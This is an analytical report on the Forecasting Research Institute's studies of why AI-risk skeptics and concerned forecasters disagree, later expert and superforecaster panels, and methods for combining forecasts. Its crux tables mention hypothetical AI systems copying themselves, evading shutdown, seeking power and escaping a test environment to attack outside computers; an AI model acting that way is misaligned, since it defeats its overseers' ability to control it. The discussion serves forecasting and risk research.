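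The four points describe the dispute well but may not explain it, because someone who already thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will tend to give low figures for each step towards it. FRI identified the points mainly from participants' comments and related forecasts, so nobody can say how much of the gap each accounts for.

### Different worldviews

The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought human extinction within a few decades was unlikely. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species. Large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread, and these participants expected humans to do badly too once AI is much more capable than they are.

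Both comparisons have some merit. Many predicted upheavals arrive late or never, and humans did contribute to many extinctions. But the record of slow change comes from a world in which humans were always the most capable species, and people design and test AI systems, whereas mammoths had no part in making humans. The participants had no agreed way to decide which difference mattered more.

The camps also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The clearest evidence is the question about a theoretical solution to alignment. The median forecast in both camps was a 5% chance of a solution by 2030. If one appeared, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic would not change. Skeptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously before they gave the theory much weight. But some skeptics also used arguments with several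 steps when they argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong.

Karger and colleagues warned in 2022 that long-term debates tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims. The comparison between slow change and extinct mammals is a good example. Facts can still influence that comparison somewhat, as they did for the concerned participant who looked into the extinctions caused by early humans.

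A difference in worldview is hard to test as an explanation, because the term can easily be applied to any disagreement that other explanations don't account for. It predicts that the same people will disagree about other subjects, as they did about other risks in 2022, but a difference in temperament predicts the same thing.

### Different starting points

A theorem proved by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out this kind of lasting disagreement. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), two rational people must end up with the same probability if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

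Suppose a jar contains either 70% red balls and 30% blue, or the reverse, and Ann and Ben think the two cases equally likely. Each privately draws one ball and puts it back. Ann draws red and says she is 70% sure that the jar is mostly red. Ben draws blue and says 30%. Each can work out from the other's number alone which colour the other drew. The two draws cancel out, so both move to 50%.

This works because Ann and Ben started at the same probability. If Ann had started at 90% and Ben at 10%, the two draws would still have cancelled out, and sharing everything they knew would have left them at 90% and 10%. Evidence that both interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between those odds doesn't change.

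The final medians in the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about 208. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need almost eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If both camps had already accounted for such evidence, it could not bring them any closer.

Bostrom and colleagues particularly doubt the assumption that people start with identical probabilities. They also note that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate. The 2023 participants did not meet the rationality condition either, because many distrusted the other side's reasoning. One skeptic said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

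The theorem therefore does not show that anyone in the study was irrational. Different starting points also explain little unless we know where they came from. They plausibly came from the expectation of slow change and the fate of the large mammals. If so, this explanation is a more exact version of the one about worldviews.

### Arguments they had already heard

The participants may have moved so little because they already knew the arguments, and a rational person should count the same evidence only once. The skeptics had spent months on these questions in 2022, and the concerned participants included AI safety researchers who must have heard the usual objections many times. If familiarity is the reason, the same arguments should have more effect on newcomers.

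*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested something close to this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

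About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
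| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups with different levels of familiarity began with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale was not the only reason the experts moved so little. This pattern would be expected if people respond mainly to arguments that are new to them. That explanation fits the skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 well.

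Kestin and Soares's study is weaker evidence about whether arguments can narrow a deep disagreement. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke. Nobody knows how people who started at 0.1% would have responded. The study had no comparison group, Soares helped write the paper, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided they had known little before. The expert group's fall came from just two people.

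The audience's overall change was also modest. Its average rose by about 0.26 on the log-odds scale, between the sizes of the shifts in the two camps' medians in 2023. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the 2023 participants seem to have changed about as much in eight weeks as an audience open to persuasion did in an hour.

### Peers, motives and reputations

Each camp's most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted the superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five alignment researchers, including Soares. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would not have changed their forecast at all if most of the five had halved their estimates. The concerned group gave more weight to the superforecasters than the skeptics gave to the researchers, but each group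 trusted its own side far more.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation for these answers is that people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important new information. A wish to fit in would produce the same answers. FRI could have distinguished between these explanations by asking participants what they would do if their colleagues changed their minds but revealed no new evidence, or if nobody would ever learn how they themselves responded. Either way, a group's views can stay fixed if every member waits for the others to change theirs.

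Some participants in the 2022 tournament may have felt this kind of pressure. One, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above Toby Ord's estimate of 10% in the question materials because they treated it as the extreme view.

People can also hold on to a belief because it marks them as members of a group. *Changing Minds* (2026), a blog post about research in social psychology, describes how changing one's mind on a contested issue can mean leaving a group, which may be worse for the person than being wrong. This could apply to a safety researcher whose colleagues and career depend on the danger being real, or to a forecaster known for resisting hype. It is less clear what the participants wanted to be true. Presumably nobody hoped for extinction, so wishful thinking should have made the concerned group easy to reassure. FRI paid participants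 by the hour regardless of their conclusions and did not measure their motives or loyalties.

Experiments with language models offer an indirect test, because people may find it less embarrassing to concede a point to a machine than to a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence in a two-round chat. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others were told they were talking to an expert.

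Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The label made no significant difference, even though 45% of those in the expert condition later wrote about their partner as a human. Boissin and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds because of the facts. If so, embarrassment at conceding to a person did little to stop them, and people can revise even beliefs that are often thought immovable.

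The experiment had no control group that chatted about something unrelated. Because it excluded people who started below 50% confidence, some of the fall may reflect regression to the mean. Other evidence also suggests that the opponent's identity might matter. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they were debating an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view. But being persuaded could instead have made people more inclined to think their opponent was an AI.

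The average believer in a conspiracy theory fell from about 85 to 75 on the confidence scale. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the change in log odds is about 0.6, more than twice the change in either camp's median in 2023. But the model's task was to rebut claims that experts reject, and it could supply facts that the believer had probably never seen. Nobody had such facts about the year 2100, and the 2023 participants were already well informed.

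People can find it harder to abandon a view they have stated in public. In the 2023 study, this may have mattered within the project, where people defended their forecasts in writing for weeks. It should have mattered less outside the project, because FRI's report used aliases. No comparison group forecast in secret, so the effect of commitment is a guess. Such an effect would not be unique to AI, since only about a third of the scientists whom Isch and colleagues surveyed said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs.

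### Whether they should have moved further

Small updates are not necessarily a fault. People who have already considered an argument should not change their forecast each time they hear it, and a consistent forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% should think a large rise unlikely. No experiment or discovery during the eight weeks settled any of the main points.

Participants also had good reason to discount arguments from skilled advocates. FRI chose concerned participants who could present their case well, and such people can find a persuasive argument whether or not their conclusion is true. Suppose they would find one 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing a persuasive argument should then multiply a skeptic's odds that the danger is real by only about 1.06. The skeptics were articulate too, so the concerned group had the same reason to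 discount their arguments.

One criticism of the participants is that they gave too little weight to the disagreement itself. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people should ideally consider that their own judgement is fallible and adjust their probabilities when others disagree. A skeptic at 0.1% who regards someone at 25% as an equally good judge might average their forecasts, which gives about 12.6%, or average their log odds, which gives about 1.8%. The two camps' medians ended at 0.12% and 20%, far from both averages, so neither camp behaved as though the other's judgement was as good as its own.

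The skeptics could justify barely moving by pointing to the superforecasters' short-term record, and the concerned participants by pointing to their knowledge of AI. But a neutral observer would have found it hard to say which advantage mattered more for forecasting the year 2100, so it is suspicious that each side was so sure its own did.

The skeptics' complete indifference to the alignment researchers is particularly hard to defend. If several people who have spent years on a problem become half as worried about it, that is at least weak evidence that it is less serious. Some skeptics may have rounded a tiny change to zero, which is understandable in a forecast that took ten minutes.

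A better test of stubbornness is whether people change their minds as much as they said they would when new evidence arrives. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, propose that rival schools agree on reputational bets about how far each result should change their minds, with scorecards to encourage them to honour the bets. The conditional forecasts from 2023, such as those about METR's findings, could serve as such bets. But FRI published them under aliases, so outsiders cannot hold any particular person to them.

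## Whether later evidence moved the two groups

In 2023, the skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI risk, but many said they would become more worried if AI systems behaved dangerously. FRI does not appear to have published any new forecasts from the 22 participants since then, so outsiders can't check whether anyone's views changed as they said they would. The next best evidence comes from the events the participants named in advance, and from FRI's repeated surveys of other superforecasters and experts since 2025.

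### The 2023 cruxes in late 2026

None of the strongest cruxes seems to have formally resolved by October 2026, and most of the deadlines are in 2030. The rules below come from Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Crux | What counts as a yes | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | By the end of 2030, METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild" | Open |
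| Superforecasters' views | In 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Cannot resolve before 2030 |
| Lethal technology | In 2030, a panel of top superforecasters is over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Cannot resolve before 2030 |
| Alignment researchers' views | By 2030, at least three of five named researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | Open |
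| War | By January 2030, two of the US, China, the EU and Russia have been officially at war for a year | Open, but the war would have to start by January 2029 |
| Election | By 2030, someone establishes that an AI autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced a democratic election | Open |
| Shutdown | By 2030, developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour | Open, and the easiest to argue about |
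| Sudden efficiency | By 2030, the computing power needed for the best result on a leading benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | Open |

The rule on dangerous abilities requires an evaluator to find all three abilities under real conditions. A model that broke out of a test environment and attacked outside computers would only partly meet the rule, and measurements of general skill don't meet it at all. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. That figure measures how much work the model can do, and is weak evidence of whether it could keep running while people tried to stop it.

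The shutdown crux has a much lower bar, since a single instance of power-seeking is enough. If a company paused a model after it escaped from a test, some people would say the crux had resolved. Others would reply that a pause does not disable a system, or that the model escaped to finish its task, not to gain power. The efficiency crux has a very high bar. One concerned participant estimated that AI was becoming ten times as efficient every two years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take four years, so even very fast progress would leave the question open.

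Much of the convergence that FRI expected also depends on certain events not happening. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the skeptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which would put them further apart. If 2030 ended without such a finding, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%, but nobody can observe that outcome before then.

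The large gains in AI capabilities since 2023 are a poor test of the skeptics' claim, because they had said that most such gains would hardly change their forecasts. The median skeptic's forecast was 0.12% whether or not AI passed a demanding test of coding ability. It was 0.12% if AI could solve novel maths problems and 0.10% if it could not. The skeptics said that demonstrations of harm or of escape from human control would matter more. Even the most alarming of these, such as AI killing people in two separate and worsening events, would have raised the median skeptic's forecast only to between 1% and 1.5%, far below the concerned group's 20%.

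Some of the promises also look unreliable. When FRI gave the concerned group about ten minutes to consider the two worsening events, its median forecast of existential catastrophe if they occurred was 37%. When FRI asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. One skeptic explained in advance that a positive finding from METR might not be alarming, because the model might only barely have the abilities and the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

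### A panel without debate

Unlike the 2023 study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives FRI repeated forecasts from a large group over several years. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). FRI looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. Most of the panel's superforecasters qualified through the IARPA contest, and the rest through their record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

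The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, though not everyone answers every survey. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry.

All three groups forecast the same events and can explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. FRI describes the surveys as monthly, though the first nine took about a year. Participants have no teams, calls or rebuttal rounds, so nobody has to answer an opponent's argument. Debate within the project is therefore unlikely to be the cause of any change in forecasts. But FRI publishes the results, so superforecasters can look up the experts' previous forecasts and move toward them.

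The experts and superforecasters on this panel mostly agreed from the start. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. Murphy and colleagues found much larger differences among the experts. Asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, so profession explains little of the disagreement among experts.

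### Nine months of updates

In its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave, in summer 2025. The question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each person assigned probabilities to the levels, and FRI calculated the average level they expected.

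| Average expected level, same people in both waves | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. This is the clearest evidence of convergence in any of FRI's AI exercises because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the first and eighth waves. In the first wave, the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By the eighth, they most often chose "technology of the century", as the experts did.

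This could have happened without any debate between the groups. New AI systems came out during those nine months, and the superforecasters had more to revise because they had underestimated progress more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament. That explanation is plausible, but FRI had no way to isolate it. Some superforecasters may have read the first wave's results and copied the experts. Individual participants also moved in both directions: 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, and these large changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

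The scale also measures importance, and an important technology can be good or bad. The superforecasters had come to expect a bigger impact from AI, but in the same wave 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. All three groups expected AI to complete tasks of between three and four hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. METR's result for Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, came out before the survey closed.

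Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI beating a benchmark based on their own 2024 forecasts, with a median of 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who expected an early date also thought that beating the benchmark would prove little. Many of its questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems are also tested every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. These objections seem reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in making them because it sells superforecasters' predictions. They also mean that many superforecasters would learn little from AI reaching a milestone they had predicted.

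### Different people and different questions

In 2022, the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the median AI expert by 2046. In the 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The superforecasters seem to have moved 13 years earlier and the experts four years later, so superforecasters now have the earlier median. The two sets of forecasts may not be directly comparable, though, because the first were for an advanced AI system and the second for AGI.

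Most of that comparison is unreliable because the two surveys defined AGI differently. In the 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the person. FRI also asked for the year when most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it is built.

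The 2026 dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. That chance would reach 50% some years later.

The panel has changed as well. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that an aggregate can shift only because different people are forecasting. If three experts say 2035, 2045 and 2060, their median is 2045. If someone who says 2070 replaces the first expert, the median becomes 2060, although nobody has changed their mind. Following individuals avoids this problem. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, but in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Someone who checked only at the end of 2025 might have thought they were steadily moving toward the skeptics.

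Readers can misinterpret a forecast even when the question stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came. Someone certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 10% if they thought a tenth of the panel would choose "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its wording.

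### Whether the groups still differ on risk

The latest forecasts of harm come from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurred, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

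Superforecasters therefore now worry about some harms from AI at least as much as experts do, and may always have done so. But this threshold is far below the ones the groups disagreed about in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. People can agree that such events are likely and still disagree about whether one could kill a tenth of humanity.

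FRI published only the experts' figures on that larger question. It asked them to assume either that AI would progress slowly up to 2030 and remain a capable assistant, or that it would progress rapidly until it could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
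| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The 2026 LEAP experts gave a lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. The drop probably has more to do with who was asked than with experts moving toward the superforecasters, whose 2022 median was 2.13%. The LEAP experts include many economists and policy researchers, whereas the 2022 figure came only from AI specialists. Without the superforecasters' 2026 figures, readers can't tell whether the gap between the groups has narrowed, or why.

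The experts' answers suggest that they would respond to evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Their median forecast for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid, and their median for 2030 is more than 12 times as high. By 2030, it should be fairly clear which scenario is closer to the truth. FRI could then ask the same people again and compare their new forecasts with their original ones.

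In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this as resolving the question, because the models were already public. The order also would not satisfy the 2023 question about mandatory testing before deployment.

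### A capability result in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to testing whether evidence changes forecasts, because participants said in advance how particular AI capabilities would affect their estimates. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities or that various safeguards were in place.

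In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If the 0.3% was meant to cover every possibility, an expert who gave both answers must, to be consistent, have thought these capabilities at most 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Such an expert should have been quite surprised when the capabilities arrived.

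Test results soon followed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that several leading models outscored most human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions that researchers developed with 57 virologists. Matching a top team is harder than beating most individuals, because team members can combine what they know, so this result does not by itself justify the full rise to 1.5%. But it should have made the experts more worried, because it showed that the models were closer to a capability the experts had said would matter.

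Experts made the 1.5% forecast before the result. To find out whether they meant it, FRI would have to ask them for an unconditional estimate now. An expert might reply that a multiple-choice test measures knowledge, and that an untrained person would still struggle with the practical work. That objection would be more convincing if the expert had recorded it before seeing the scores.

A later study addressed both problems. In August 2025, an organisation called Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about a randomised trial, already under way, of whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted the trial's results and recorded how different outcomes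 would change their forecasts of biological risk.

This is much closer to Kahneman's protocol than the 2023 study. The experiment measures practical help directly, finishes within months, and has both groups commit themselves beforehand. Its main limitation is that the novices used models available in 2025. If those models gave little help, a worried expert could accept the result and still expect later models to give more. FRI could allow for this by also asking, before each trial, how much the result should change people's forecasts about the next generation of models.

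## When a combined forecast should beat either group

A reader with no good way to choose between two forecasts can average them. If the experts guess too high and the superforecasters too low, their errors partly cancel. But if both groups guess too low, the average will also be too low. In 2022 both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so no average of their forecasts could have corrected the error.

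### The diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, expresses the benefit of averaging as an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity.

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual answers and their mean. Suppose three people guess how many US states will pass an AI law next year, and the answer turns out to be 20. They say 17, 23 and 35, which average 25. Their squared errors are 9, 9 and 225, or 81 on average. The squared distances from 25 are 64, 4 and 100, or 56 on average. The average guess missed by 5, so its squared error is 25, which equals the average squared error minus the diversity (81 − 56).

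Diversity can't be negative, so the average forecast is never less accurate than its members are on average. The exact identity may not hold for other measures of error, but *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average still does better in expectation than an answer picked at random, as long as the measure is strictly convex, meaning that each extra unit of error adds more to the penalty than the last.

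The theorem is weaker than people sometimes claim. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out, it does not imply that the crowd beats most of its members, and in the example two of the three people were closer than the average. More diversity doesn't guarantee a more accurate average either, one of the complaints in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). If the third person had said 50 instead of 35, diversity would have risen from 56 to 206, but the squared error of the average would also have risen, from 25 to 100.

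On a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 0% or 100%, so both groups' forecasts err in the same direction and their average can't beat the closer one. Over several questions, the average can beat both groups if each is closer on some of them. Suppose the experts give 80% to an event that happens and 60% to one that doesn't, while the superforecasters give 40% and 20%. Each group has an average Brier score of 0.20. The averaged forecasts, 60% and 40%, have a better score of 0.16. Extinction by 2100 is a single question, so averaging can only protect the reader against picking the worse group.

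A second formula of Page's shows why adding more people of the same kind soon stops helping. For n people, the expected squared error of their average is

B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n,

where B is their average bias, V the average variance of their errors and C the average covariance, which measures how far the errors move together. Suppose nobody is biased, V is 100 and C is 50. One person's typical error is then 10, ten people's average has a typical error of 7.4, and a thousand people's has 7.1. By this logic, another hundred superforecasters would hardly have improved the 2022 forecasts. A group that makes different mistakes might have.

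### Two groups of unequal skill

Now treat each group's forecast as a single number and suppose that neither group is biased. Let the better group's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the worse group's a standard deviation of r, and let c be the correlation between them. The general formula that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give in *The forecast combination puzzle* then puts the error variance of the equal-weight average at

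(1 + r² + 2cr) / 4.

The average beats the better group when this is less than 1, that is, when r² + 2cr − 3 < 0. Solving for r gives

r < −c + √(c² + 3).

| Correlation of errors (c) | Averaging beats the better group if r is below | Reduction in typical error if the groups are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 5% |

If the two groups' errors are independent, their average beats the better group as long as the worse group's error variance is less than three times the better group's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, find the same limit for a person averaging their own estimate with someone's advice. But experts and superforecasters read the same news and increasingly each other's forecasts, so their errors are probably well correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the average does worse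 than the better group once the worse group's typical error is more than about 11% larger, and averaging gains little even if the groups are equally accurate.

Bias makes the condition less reliable. If one group consistently overestimates the risk and the other is right on average, the combined forecast has half of that bias, however many questions the groups answer.

### Choosing the weights

Forecasters have known about these gains since 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of monthly forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reprints their example, in which the two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had a mean squared error of 150.

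Bates and Granger also worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts of unequal quality. In the notation above, the better group should get a weight of

(r² − cr) / (1 + r² − 2cr),

and the worse group should get the rest. The table shows the results when the worse group's typical error is half as large again as the better group's (r = 1.5).

| Correlation (c) | Best weight on the better group | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with equal weights |
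|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 0.98 | 1.19 |

The better group's error is 1, so with the best weights the combination always does at least as well as the better group. When the better group's weight is 124%, the worse group's is −24%. This weight is negative whenever c is greater than 1/r. The worse group then makes much the same mistakes as the better one, only larger, so subtracting a little of its forecast removes some of the shared error. Few organisers would be willing to tell a panel of experts that its forecast had a negative weight.

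In practice nobody knows r or c. Weights estimated from past results often do worse than equal ones, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* and reported that simple averages remain hard to beat. In a competition with 100,000 data series, reported in 2020, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

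Claeskens and colleagues argue that equal weights can beat estimated weights because the estimates are noisy. Using a weight that is a distance d from the best one increases the expected squared error by d² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, equal weights do better whenever the standard deviation of the estimated weight is greater than the distance between the best weight and 50%.

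Suppose that c is 0.5 and the worse group's typical error is 20% larger than the better group's. The best weight on the better group is then 68%, so an estimate of that weight has to be accurate to within about 18 percentage points to improve on equal weights. If the errors are well-behaved, this takes roughly 22 independent questions. If the worse group's error is only 10% larger, improving on equal weights takes more than 80. The groups were almost equally accurate on FRI's 38 scored tournament questions, so equal weights would probably have been the safer choice.

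Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, that the usual statistical tests can rarely distinguish one set of weights from another. In their simulations, the best weight on one of the forecasts was 25%, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the test failed more than half the time to detect that equal weighting was worse. They propose estimating the forecasting models and the weights together, but this doesn't work when the forecasts come from people.

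The puzzle is a weaker objection to weighting two groups than to weighting 20 forecasters, because there is only one weight to estimate. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if one person's error is 50% larger than the other's, weighting beats averaging even when the person doing the weighting misjudges the difference in ability by half. They assume that the errors are independent, though, and a misjudged weight could reduce accuracy more if the errors are correlated.

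### Using past performance

Organisers can also give individuals different weights. In the best-known method, developed by Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, experts give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Experts get a large weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the answer about nine times in ten, and those with poor enough calibration get no weight.

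A simpler approach is the "select crowd", which Huang, Broomell and Golman describe in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. The organisers rank people by past accuracy and average the forecasts of the best few with equal weights, so they don't have to estimate a precise weight for everyone. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* recommends this for groups of perhaps 30 to 100 people with known records. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) supports the approach, finding that small elite crowds of forecasters beat larger ones.

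Selecting the best individuals can produce a panel whose members make the same mistakes. David Budescu and Eva Chen instead measured how much better the crowd did with each person than without them. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, they applied this measure to 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events. Weighting the people who improved the crowd worked better than weighting everyone equally or by their own accuracy. By this measure, an AI expert with a mediocre score could improve a panel of superforecasters by being right on the questions they get wrong.

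Language models provide some evidence that weaker forecasters can complement each other. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster when combined using weights learned from separate questions. Each group had about 70 candidate pairs on average, so this doesn't show that an ordinary pair would win. Adding more models did not consistently help.

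Past results can also help correct an error that all the forecasters share. In Bates and Granger's example, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* adjusts each combined forecast by half of the previous month's error, which cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103. A panel that had underestimated AI benchmark scores for several years could raise its next forecasts in the same way.

All these methods assume that the people who did well before will do well again, or that old mistakes will continue. Either assumption is plausible for forecasts of next year's benchmarks but untested for forecasts about 2100.

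### Pushing averages toward the extremes

Averaging can also make a group too cautious. Suppose Ann and Ben had both drawn red balls in the earlier jar example. Each would be 70% sure that the jar was mostly red, so their average would also be 70%. But two red balls are stronger evidence than one, and justify 84%.

Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the average further from 50%. They often do this by multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that for two people the right number is 2 if both started at 50%, both are well calibrated, and their evidence is independent given the outcome. Doubling the average log odds is the same as multiplying the two people's odds.

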